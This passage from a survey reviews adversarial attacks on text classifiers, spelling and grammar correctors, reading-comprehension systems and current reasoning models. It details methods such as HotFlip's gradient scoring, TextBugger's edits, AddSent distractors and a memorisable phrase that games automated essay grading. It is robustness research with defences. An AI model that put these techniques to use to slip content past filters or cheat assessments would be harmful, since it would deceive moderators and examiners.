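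People might choose better synonyms than algorithms do. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this with 43 online workers and 170 IMDB reviews. The researchers told the workers to preserve the meaning and grammar, and let them replace single words but not add or delete any. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier, a BERT-like model (RoBERTa), and how each change affected its confidence.

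The workers flipped the label of 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler and 38.2% for the genetic attack. In a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar, they had flipped 86%. When a separate group of people judged the successful examples, 58% of the human-made ones kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's and 86% of the genetic attack's. The human versions were no more natural overall, though they introduced grammatical errors less often than TextFooler's.

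The people's successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler and 3,558 for the genetic attack. That comparison leaves out the queries that the researchers used to show the workers which words mattered. Even so, the difficulty seems to come partly from the task itself, since people also find it hard to change a classifier's label one word at a time without changing what the review says.

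### Do readers notice?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether each review was written by a person or altered by a computer. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 61.5% of the reviews altered by TextFooler.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, found much less suspicion. They collected 3,715 ratings of one-sentence film reviews on a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text unaltered) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). Original reviews averaged 2.05, those altered by the genetic attack 2.23 and those altered by TextFooler 2.24. The gap between these two attacks and the originals narrowly missed statistical significance. BAE's reviews averaged 2.68, making them slightly more suspicious than those from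 an attack that introduces misspellings, which averaged 2.55. Raters gave only 21% of TextFooler's reviews a 4 or 5, compared with 17% of the originals.

Participants in the two studies answered different questions. People who must choose between "human" and "computer-altered" may pick the second because of a slight doubt that they would rate 2 on a five-point scale. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled texts evenly across degrees of alteration, up to 40% of the words, and found that heavier alteration made people more suspicious. Their figure is therefore probably too high for the texts that these attacks usually produce.

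Newer attacks still don't reliably preserve meaning. BeamAttack uses a masked language model to suggest replacements and can also delete words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which only 7% of the attack's sampled texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. The sample came from one data set and mostly from attacks on a classifier that had been hardened against them, so it may show BeamAttack at its worst.

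### Do attackers need to be subtle?

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) questions whether it matters if readers suspect that a text has been altered. As Tonni and colleagues summarise the argument, someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs readers to understand it, even if they can tell that the text was changed. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared documents, whose readers may know about the alterations and not care.

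The reply is persuasive for insults but much less so for phishing emails or fake reviews, which fail if they look odd. It also justifies only visible changes, not changes of meaning, because an insult that a word swap turns into nonsense no longer serves the attacker's purpose, even though it gets past the filter. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has little need for careful synonyms, since deliberate misspellings are simpler and usually easier to read.

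### Why classifiers were convenient targets

Each step of a word-replacement attack is easy to automate when the target is a classifier. The attack succeeds if the predicted label changes, which a program can check without understanding the text. If the replacement words are true synonyms, the correct label stays the same, so nobody has to relabel the altered text.

The confidence score is just as useful, because it shows whether a change that failed to flip the label still brought the classifier closer to flipping it. TextFooler uses the score to rank words and choose replacements, and the genetic algorithm uses it to choose parents. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) has access only to the label, so it begins by replacing words with random synonyms, in up to 30% of positions, until the label flips. It then restores as many original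 words as it can while keeping the wrong label, and uses a genetic algorithm to improve the result.

Shared data sets also made attacks easier to compare. Jin and colleagues followed Alzantot and colleagues in testing 1,000 random examples, and Li and colleagues reused the same test samples, so one table could compare a new attack with earlier ones. The approach is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents another genetic search guided by word embeddings and measures it by the fall in classifiers' accuracy.

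Judging meaning always took more effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier papers that introduced attacks. Three used no human judges, and only two reported using more than ten.

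## Misspellings, character edits and spelling correctors

Misspelling a word avoids most of the problems that synonyms cause, because readers can usually tell which word the writer meant. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to sort news articles by topic. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on unaltered articles and 85.7% on articles with a few changed characters, although all the changed articles had fooled a classifier.

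### How HotFlip chooses a character

HotFlip is a white-box attack on classifiers that read text character by character. These classifiers represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place for that character and a 0 in the place for every other character in the alphabet. Changing the letter a to b therefore means adding a vector v with −1 in the place for a, +1 in the place for b, and 0 elsewhere.

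To estimate how much this would raise the classifier's loss J, HotFlip uses the same gradient score as some word attacks. With one-hot vectors, the score reduces to a subtraction:

∇J · v = ∂J/∂x_ij(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij(a)

Here x_ij is the j-th character of the i-th word, and the two terms are the gradient's entries for b and a at that position. A 200-character article with a 70-character alphabet allows 13,800 single-character swaps, which HotFlip can score with one forward and one backward pass.

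In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, a classifier labelled an article about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as "World" with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled it "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The gradients below are made up to show how HotFlip could have chosen that change. The entry for the original letter, "d", is 0.3.

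| New last letter | Result | Gradient entry | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | moon | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| P | mooP | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| x | moox | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| t | moot | −0.2 | −0.5 |

"Moon" has the highest score, but HotFlip rejects it because Ebrahimi and colleagues allow a change only if the result is not in the vocabulary. A real word is more likely to alter the meaning. The attack therefore chooses "mooP". The estimate has to rank the swaps well, but it doesn't have to predict the loss exactly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, so in the real example it rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0.

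HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of character swaps. Turning "mood" into "moxod" replaces the second "o" with "x", the "d" with "o", and the empty place after the word with "d". Adding up the scores of three swaps would unfairly favor insertions, so the attack divides each total by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps.

To combine several edits, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions (ten in these experiments). It scores the single edits, keeps the ten best altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and scores the next edit. The score of a series of three edits is

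∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after edit c₁, and x₂ is the text after c₁ and c₂. Recomputing the gradient matters because the first edit can change which second edit works best. Five edits to the 200-character article take about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, whereas running the classifier on every candidate would take about 700,000 forward passes.

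The classifier under attack, trained on AG News, was 91.7% accurate. HotFlip succeeded on 98.2% of the articles, reducing accuracy to about 2%. In a separate test on a tenth of the articles, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average, which is eight or nine characters in a 200-character article. It fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label.

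Training a model on HotFlip's examples reduced the attack's success rate to 69.3%, while training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.6%. The model trained on HotFlip's examples was still easy to fool, partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues produced those examples with a faster, weaker version of the attack.

Character-level classifiers can read misspellings because they compute an embedding for any string, but changing one letter can move the embedding far from that of the original word. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the words with the nearest embeddings were "moral" and "coral".

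Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words, with strict limits on the similarity and part of speech of replacement words. Changing one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. That fits the low success rates of the stricter TextFooler. The character version was much more effective, and they later extended it to translation.

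### Attacks that need only the classifier's scores

An attacker without gradients can find the important words by querying the model and then misspell them. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced an attack of this kind called DeepWordBug. One of its scoring rules compares the end of the text with and without a word:

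score(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

where F is the classifier's score for its prediction. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the score of "favorite" is F("favorite restaurant") minus F("restaurant"). DeepWordBug then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a letter in each of the highest-scoring words.

Which letter an attack changes hardly matters against a classifier that looks up whole words, because the classifier has a limited dictionary and gives every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. "Artsit" and "Artst", for example, both become "unknown". Across eight data sets, DeepWordBug reduced the accuracy of a word-level network by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 7% when the attack chose words at random. The best scoring rule against a character-level network reduced its accuracy by 49%.

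These figures come from a generous limit of 30 single-letter edits per text, and the published algorithm makes all 30 even if the label flips sooner. Thirty edits are few for a long email but many for a short news item. One altered email contains the words "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve", which many readers would struggle to understand.

The "unknown" embedding may also favour one label. In Gao and colleagues' email dataset, about 70% of unknown words occurred in spam. Misspellings therefore made ordinary emails look like spam more easily than they disguised spam as ordinary email, which is a spammer's goal.

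*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) widens the attacker's choice to five edits for each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. It keeps the edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The white-box version ranks words by gradient. The black-box version saves queries on long texts by first classifying each sentence separately to find the important ones.

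Li and colleagues tested the black-box version on commercial services. The first four rows below are for IMDB reviews and the last is for toxic comments. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

| Service | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger | TextBugger success after a spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
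| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |

Readers gave the original label to 94.9% of texts altered by the TextBugger attack and 95.5% of unaltered ones. Li and colleagues also asked these readers to mark anything suspicious, and the readers found 30% of the errors the attack had added and 38% of those already in the texts.

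TextBugger does not always change so few words. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in tests on other classifiers, and damaged 98% of the web addresses in a set of tweets. Misspelt words are still readable, but a link stops working when its address is misspelt, so the altered tweet may be useless to a scammer even if it gets past the filter.

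### Spelling correction as a defence

The obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. In the table above, a Microsoft spelling checker removed much of TextBugger's success, but far from all of it. One reason is that TextBugger can replace whole words, and the checker reversed fewer than 10% of those replacements.

Gao and colleagues put a simple autocorrector in front of a news classifier that was 88% accurate on unaltered text. When the DeepWordBug attack inserted one letter into each chosen word, the autocorrector raised accuracy from 12% to 82%. When it deleted two letters instead, accuracy rose only from 14% to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

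Both tests may overstate how well the defence works. The researchers generated the altered texts before running the corrector on them, so the attacks could not search for misspellings that it would miss.

### Reading scrambled words

Ordinary spelling checkers tend to look for words a few edits away from the misspelling, so they struggle when several letters are out of place. People handle such words much better if the first and last letters stay in place. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) based a spelling corrector on this ability in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, the spelling correction paper that Belinkov and Glass named.

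The network represents each word with three vectors. One records the first letter, one records the last, and one counts the letters in between, ignoring their order. "University" and "Uinervtisy" therefore have the same vectors, since both start with U, end with y, and have two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v in between. A recurrent network reads these vectors word by word and predicts each correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000, using the preceding words as context.

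Sakaguchi and colleagues altered every word longer than three letters in a set of test sentences, apart from words with numbers in them. They either scrambled the middle letters, deleted one or inserted one. This table gives the percentage of words that each system restored:

| System | Scrambled | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 99.0% | 85.7% | 96.7% |
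| Enchant (spelling checker) | 57.2% | 37.0% | 88.5% |
| Character-level convolutional network | 17.2% | 21.3% | 35.0% |

The semi-character network corrected "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" to "Cambridge University", while Enchant produced "Brigade Nerviness" and the convolutional network produced "Cambridge Minority". In a smaller test, two commercial checkers restored 54% to 55% of scrambled words, about the same as Enchant.

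The 99% result is impressive, but it is partly due to the network's input, which doesn't change when the middle letters are scrambled. The network only has to tell apart words that have the same first and last letters and differ only in the order of their middle letters. Deletion is a harder test because it destroys information. For example, "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss", and removing the "l" from "place" leaves "pace", a correctly spelled word.

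The changes were also random rather than chosen to make the network fail. By the definition used for the other attacks, this is a test of robustness to noise, not an attack, so the number of attacks on spelling correctors is even smaller than it appears.

### One or two letters against BERT

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) used this network to defend classifiers and tested it against an attacker who can swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The attacker cannot change the first or last letter of a word, or alter very common words or words of fewer than four letters.

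For a one-letter attack, the attacker tries every permitted edit until one flips the label. For a two-letter attack, the attacker keeps the most damaging first edit and tries every permitted edit to the other words.

On one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and to 24.6% with two. Guessing would give about 50%. In a small check, people found that 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

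A simpler classifier that looked up whole words was less accurate than BERT on clean text but more accurate under attack, falling from 79.2% to 58.6% with one edit. A classifier that read only characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of distinct inputs that an attacker can create for each model. The word-level model treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same "unknown" word, so if one misspelling fails to change the label, the others will probably fail too. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces and processes each misspelling differently, which gives the attacker many more chances to change the label.

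The defence puts a word recogniser, based on the semi-character network, in front of the classifier. When the recogniser cannot identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser trained on more text, or replace the word with a neutral one such as "a". The attacker searches for edits that make the combined recogniser and classifier mislabel the text.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Words the recogniser gets wrong |
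|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% | – |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| Recogniser, neutral word for unknown words | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% |

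The neutral word gave the best protection under attack even though that recogniser made more mistakes than the one with a second recogniser behind it. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of (number of distinct outputs ÷ number of misspelt versions)

Two outputs count as distinct only if the classifier treats them as different inputs. Suppose a word has ten possible misspellings. One corrector restores seven and passes on the other three unchanged, so it produces four distinct outputs and has a sensitivity of 40%. Another restores six and turns the other four into "a", so it produces two distinct outputs and has a sensitivity of 20%. The second corrector makes more mistakes, but it leaves the attacker one wrong input to try instead of three.

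For BERT, sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral-word recogniser, 14.7% with the one that used a second recogniser, and 30.3% with the one that left unknown words unchanged. After one edit, the two best defences differed in accuracy by only two points, so BERT's results alone are weak evidence for the argument.

The word-level classifier's results are better evidence. After one edit, its accuracy was 63.2% when unknown words were left unchanged and 59.6% with the second recogniser, even though that recogniser made about a third fewer mistakes. The classifier maps all unchanged misspellings to the same "unknown" token, so the variety among them is harmless, whereas a wrong guess by the second recogniser gives it a real but incorrect word.

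When Pruthi and colleagues used BERT to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, the neutral-word defence kept accuracy at 82.5% after two edits, compared with 31.0% without it. But it reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelt names.

The protection also depends on the limits placed on the attacker. In *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) allowed up to 30 edits per text, including changes to the first and last letters of words, as in "enver" for "never". They found that the semi-character recogniser did poorly when many words were misspelt. They instead trained a classifier to give a word and its misspelling nearly the same embedding, and the classifier's accuracy fell by only 6.8% on average across five data sets.

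A difference in attacks may explain why that result seems to conflict with the failure of training on attacks in the table above. Liu and colleagues used gradients to choose important words and then misspelt each at random, while Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit. Liu and colleagues' defence might do worse against the more thorough search.

Interest in these attacks has partly shifted to using them as training material. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, discusses TextBugger under adversarial training, as a way to generate misspellings.

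### Attacking the correctors

A spelling corrector is an unusual target for an attack because its normal input already contains errors. The misspellings that disturb a sentiment classifier are what a corrector is meant to fix. Synonym swaps are also a poor fit because they change the correct output. If an attacker replaces "quick" with "fast", the corrector should leave "fast" alone. The attacker therefore has to define success as the corrector failing either to restore a known correct sentence or to fix errors that were there before the attack.

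*Improving Grammatical Error Correction Models with Purpose-Built Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Zheng, 2020) uses the first definition. It attacks grammatical error correctors, sequence-to-sequence models that repair grammar and word choice as well as spelling. The attack starts with a correct sentence and finds the words the corrector gives the lowest probability in its output. It replaces them with human mistakes from the corrector's training data or, if it finds none, applies rules such as changing a verb's tense. The attack succeeds if the corrector does not return the original sentence.

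They measured the damage with F0.5, a standard score for correctors:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

where P is the share of the system's corrections that match a human's and R is the share of the human's corrections that the system made. The formula gives more weight to P because a wrong correction is worse than a missed one. On a standard set of student essays, one added error per sentence reduced a leading system's score from 0.592 to 0.434, and three reduced it to 0.317.

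Some of these failures may not be mistakes. In one of Wang and Zheng's examples, the attack changed "should give" to "should gave" and "your business" to "their business". Any corrector should fix "gave", but "their business" is grammatical, and nothing in the sentence indicates that the writer meant "your". A corrector that fixed only "gave" would fail the test even though it had worked correctly.

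The second definition suits an attacker with a practical motive. Some automated language tests grade learners by the number of corrections a system makes, so a candidate can cheat by getting the system to overlook errors. The candidate cannot query the system during the exam, and any trick must be simple enough to memorise.

In *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, Raina, Lu and Gales (2022) looked for one short phrase that candidates could add after every sentence. They built it one word at a time, choosing words that minimised the average number of corrections on a set of training essays. Adding a four-word phrase after a full stop increased the number of sentences the system left uncorrected by almost 40% on one set of test essays and by more than 100% on two others. The attack also carried over to a corrector with a different design.

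The full stop worked better than a comma or colon, apparently because few of the system's training examples had more than one sentence. A human examiner would notice the same odd phrase repeated after every sentence, but the attack is meant for essays that no human reads.

Word swaps were much less effective. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, found that changing male pronouns and titles to female ones reduced corrections by 7.2% on one test set, a difference of six corrections across 40 sentences. A fixed list of 14 replacements, including "metamorphosis" for "life", reduced the average number of corrections in the affected sentences by about 5% to 6% on two other sets, but the essays would make much less sense.

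Raina and colleagues described work on attacking grammar correctors as limited, and *Beyond Hard Samples* (2023) noted that researchers had explored word substitutions less for this task than for others. A more recent attack targets the automatic metrics that grade correctors. Like a classifier, a metric gives the attacker a single score to manipulate. In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), Goto, Sakai and Watanabe built systems to exploit four kinds of metric that score a correction without comparing it to a human's. These systems outscored the best genuine correctors.

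## Adding and rewriting whole sentences, chiefly in reading comprehension

Most of the attacks on reading comprehension counted above work on whole sentences. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the passage intact and added a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but was not one. The systems they attacked were trained on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span of words that the system has to find in the paragraph.

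In one example from Jia and Liang, a paragraph says that the quarterback John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", the BiDAF system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, and BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean". The correct answer is still Elway, because the added sentence is about a different man, number and game.

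### How AddSent builds a distracting sentence

The AddSent attack starts by altering the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words in an embedding space. In Jia and Liang's example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". Any sentence built from the altered question should therefore not answer the original one. If AddSent finds no word to change, it stops.

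Next, it supplies a false answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types and chose one false answer for each by hand. The false answer for any person is "Jeff Dean", and the one used in this example is "Central Park". About 50 handwritten grammatical rules then turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

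The rules often produce clumsy sentences, so five online workers each write a corrected version. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. AddSent appends each remaining version to the paragraph in turn, runs the system, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, appends one randomly chosen approved version and never queries the system.

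### Searching for strings of words

A second attack, AddAny, ignores grammar and appends ten words that it finds by searching. The search relies on F1, the usual score for answers on SQuAD:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of words in the system's answer that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the system gave. If the correct answer is "John Elway", then "quarterback John Elway" has a P of 2/3 and an R of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8, while "Jeff Dean" scores 0. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

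AddAny starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that most reduces the expected F1. This is the average F1 score of the system's possible answers, weighted by the probability the system gives each one. Suppose a system gives the correct answer, "John Elway", a probability of 0.7 and "Peyton Manning" 0.3, for an expected F1 of 0.7. A word that shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers it to 0.6, which is progress even though the system still answers "John Elway". AddAny uses these probabilities to choose words, much as a synonym attack uses a classifier's confidence score.

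The search can take many queries. For a ten-word question, each pass through the positions uses up to 300. If three passes fail, AddAny adds four more random starting strings and searches all five for three more passes, for a maximum of about 5,400 queries.

### Results for systems and people

Jia and Liang tested 1,000 questions on two kinds of network, each as a single network and as an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions. AddCommon is a version of AddAny that cannot deliberately draw on the question's words. The table gives F1 scores:

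| Who answers | No attack | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

They also ran AddSent on 12 published systems that they had not used while developing it. Across all 16 systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust system scored 46.6.

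Human scores fell 13 points under AddSent, mostly because AddSent picks the worst result from up to five versions. People who slip at random on 5% of questions would slip at least once in five tries about 23% of the time. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because it uses only one version. Under AddOneSent, human scores fell 3.4 points, while the four systems' scores fell by an average of 32.

When AddSent made a system fail, the system took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question, in which AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

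AddAny lowered scores far more than AddSent, but its strings exploited the quirks of one system. Strings that reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 2.7 reduced the single Match-LSTM only to 48.8. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those chosen to fool the BiDAF ensemble reduced the single Match-LSTM to 32.7, not far above the 27.3 from sentences chosen to fool the Match-LSTM itself. The weakness that AddSent exposes therefore seems to be common to these systems.

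### A different mistake from the one synonym attacks expose

A classifier that changes its label when a true synonym replaces a word is too sensitive to a difference that does not matter. AddSent adds a new statement to the passage, which changes what the passage says but not the right answer. A system that fails this test is not sensitive enough to a difference that does matter, a weakness Jia and Liang call "overstability".

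They illustrate this with the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would answer it. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" does not, because the person and the year are wrong. A system that accepts both sentences as answers is matching the general structure of the question and missing the details.

The pattern of failures supports this explanation. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those on which the BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent, but only 11.8% of those on which it failed. When one word of a short question is changed to make a distractor, the two have few words in common, whereas a distractor made this way from a long question still shares most of its words. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that a distractor fails when it lacks one of the question words that most influenced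 the prediction. For "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the system, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" did.

### Training on one attack

Training a system on distractors protected it mainly against distractors of the same kind. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on unrepaired AddSent sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", the retrained system's F1 was 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of names as answers.

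Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested that explanation on a stronger version of BiDAF. They made a more varied training set by inserting each distractor at a random place and drawing its false answer from the other SQuAD answers of the same type. Distractors appeared in 20% of the training examples. These are the F1 scores:

| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | At a random place | At the start, new false answers |
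|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the distractors mattered more than the choice of false answers. A system trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.8 when they were at the start and 60.2 when they were at the end. A system trained with a fixed list of false answers scored only about four points lower when the list changed.

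Word embeddings place many opposites close together, so Wang and Bansal also added markers showing whether each word had a synonym or antonym in the other text. With varied training, the markers raised F1 under AddSent from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered most of the small loss on ordinary questions. Without that training, they raised it only from 42.5 to 44.6, presumably because a system rarely needs them to answer ordinary SQuAD questions.

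A high score after training on an attack may therefore show only that the system recognises that attack. Even the varied distractors all follow AddSent's method, so these results do not show that the system would resist distractors built another way. Training that disturbs word embeddings instead of adding sentences has helped less. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5% in F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent for RoBERTa, and about 1% more from a refined method. Such training encourages a system to ignore small changes, which is not the main problem here.

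### Irrelevant text and current language models

The systems above were small networks trained for one task. Current language models are much better readers, but irrelevant text still affects them. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They gave each model the same questions with nothing added, with a random document, and with a distractor that a language model had written to suit the question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, the scores were:

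| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Question-specific distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

As with AddSent, text that resembled the question did the most harm, but not on every data set. On another set of multi-step questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower with a random document (41.0) than with a question-specific distractor (63.3). Lee and colleagues removed distractors that would help answer the question. But a distractor can also contradict the evidence, and then a changed answer is not clearly a mistake.

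In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added single sentences to mathematics problems. They used an automated search to find three that could be appended to any problem: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested these on 225 problems. DeepSeek R1's error rate was 1.5% without the added sentences and 4.5% when they counted a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer.

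That threefold increase is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that errs on 1.5% of single attempts would err at least once in three attempts about 4.4% of the time, even if the added sentences had no effect. The results for single sentences avoid this problem. The advice on saving multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, and the remark about cats left them unchanged. The question about 175 doubled them, but it is a misleading hint rather than an irrelevant remark. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the remark about cats multiplied errors by 1.24, although the paper's abstract reports that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

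*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Akimitsu tested 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Akimitsu asked for an explanation in half of the trials and ran every combination five times, producing 45,402 scored responses. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to about 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

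| Type of model | Number | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the three drops in accuracy do not differ significantly, but this depends partly on the measure. Models that reason by default lost 17% of their initial accuracy and those with no reasoning mode lost 31%, though five models are too few for a firm comparison. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop caused by the passage.

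Another AI model graded most of the answers, but that does not seem to explain the drop, which was larger, at 21 points, on the answers that a fixed rule could grade. The study has no human comparison, so it does not show how many economists the same passages would mislead.

Longer reasoning can even lower some models' accuracy on questions that contain irrelevant statements. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematical statements mixed in. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of them correctly with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not change significantly.

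### Rewriting a sentence instead of adding one

A paraphrase attack is closer to a synonym attack, since it tries to change the predicted label while keeping the meaning. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. They started with more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each pairing an original with a machine translation of its Czech version. A parser identified the grammatical structure of both sentences so the network could learn to turn one structure into another.

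An attacker gives the network a template that describes only the top of the new sentence's structure, such as a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One part of the network expands the template into a full structure, and another writes the sentence. With that template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly but got the paraphrase wrong.

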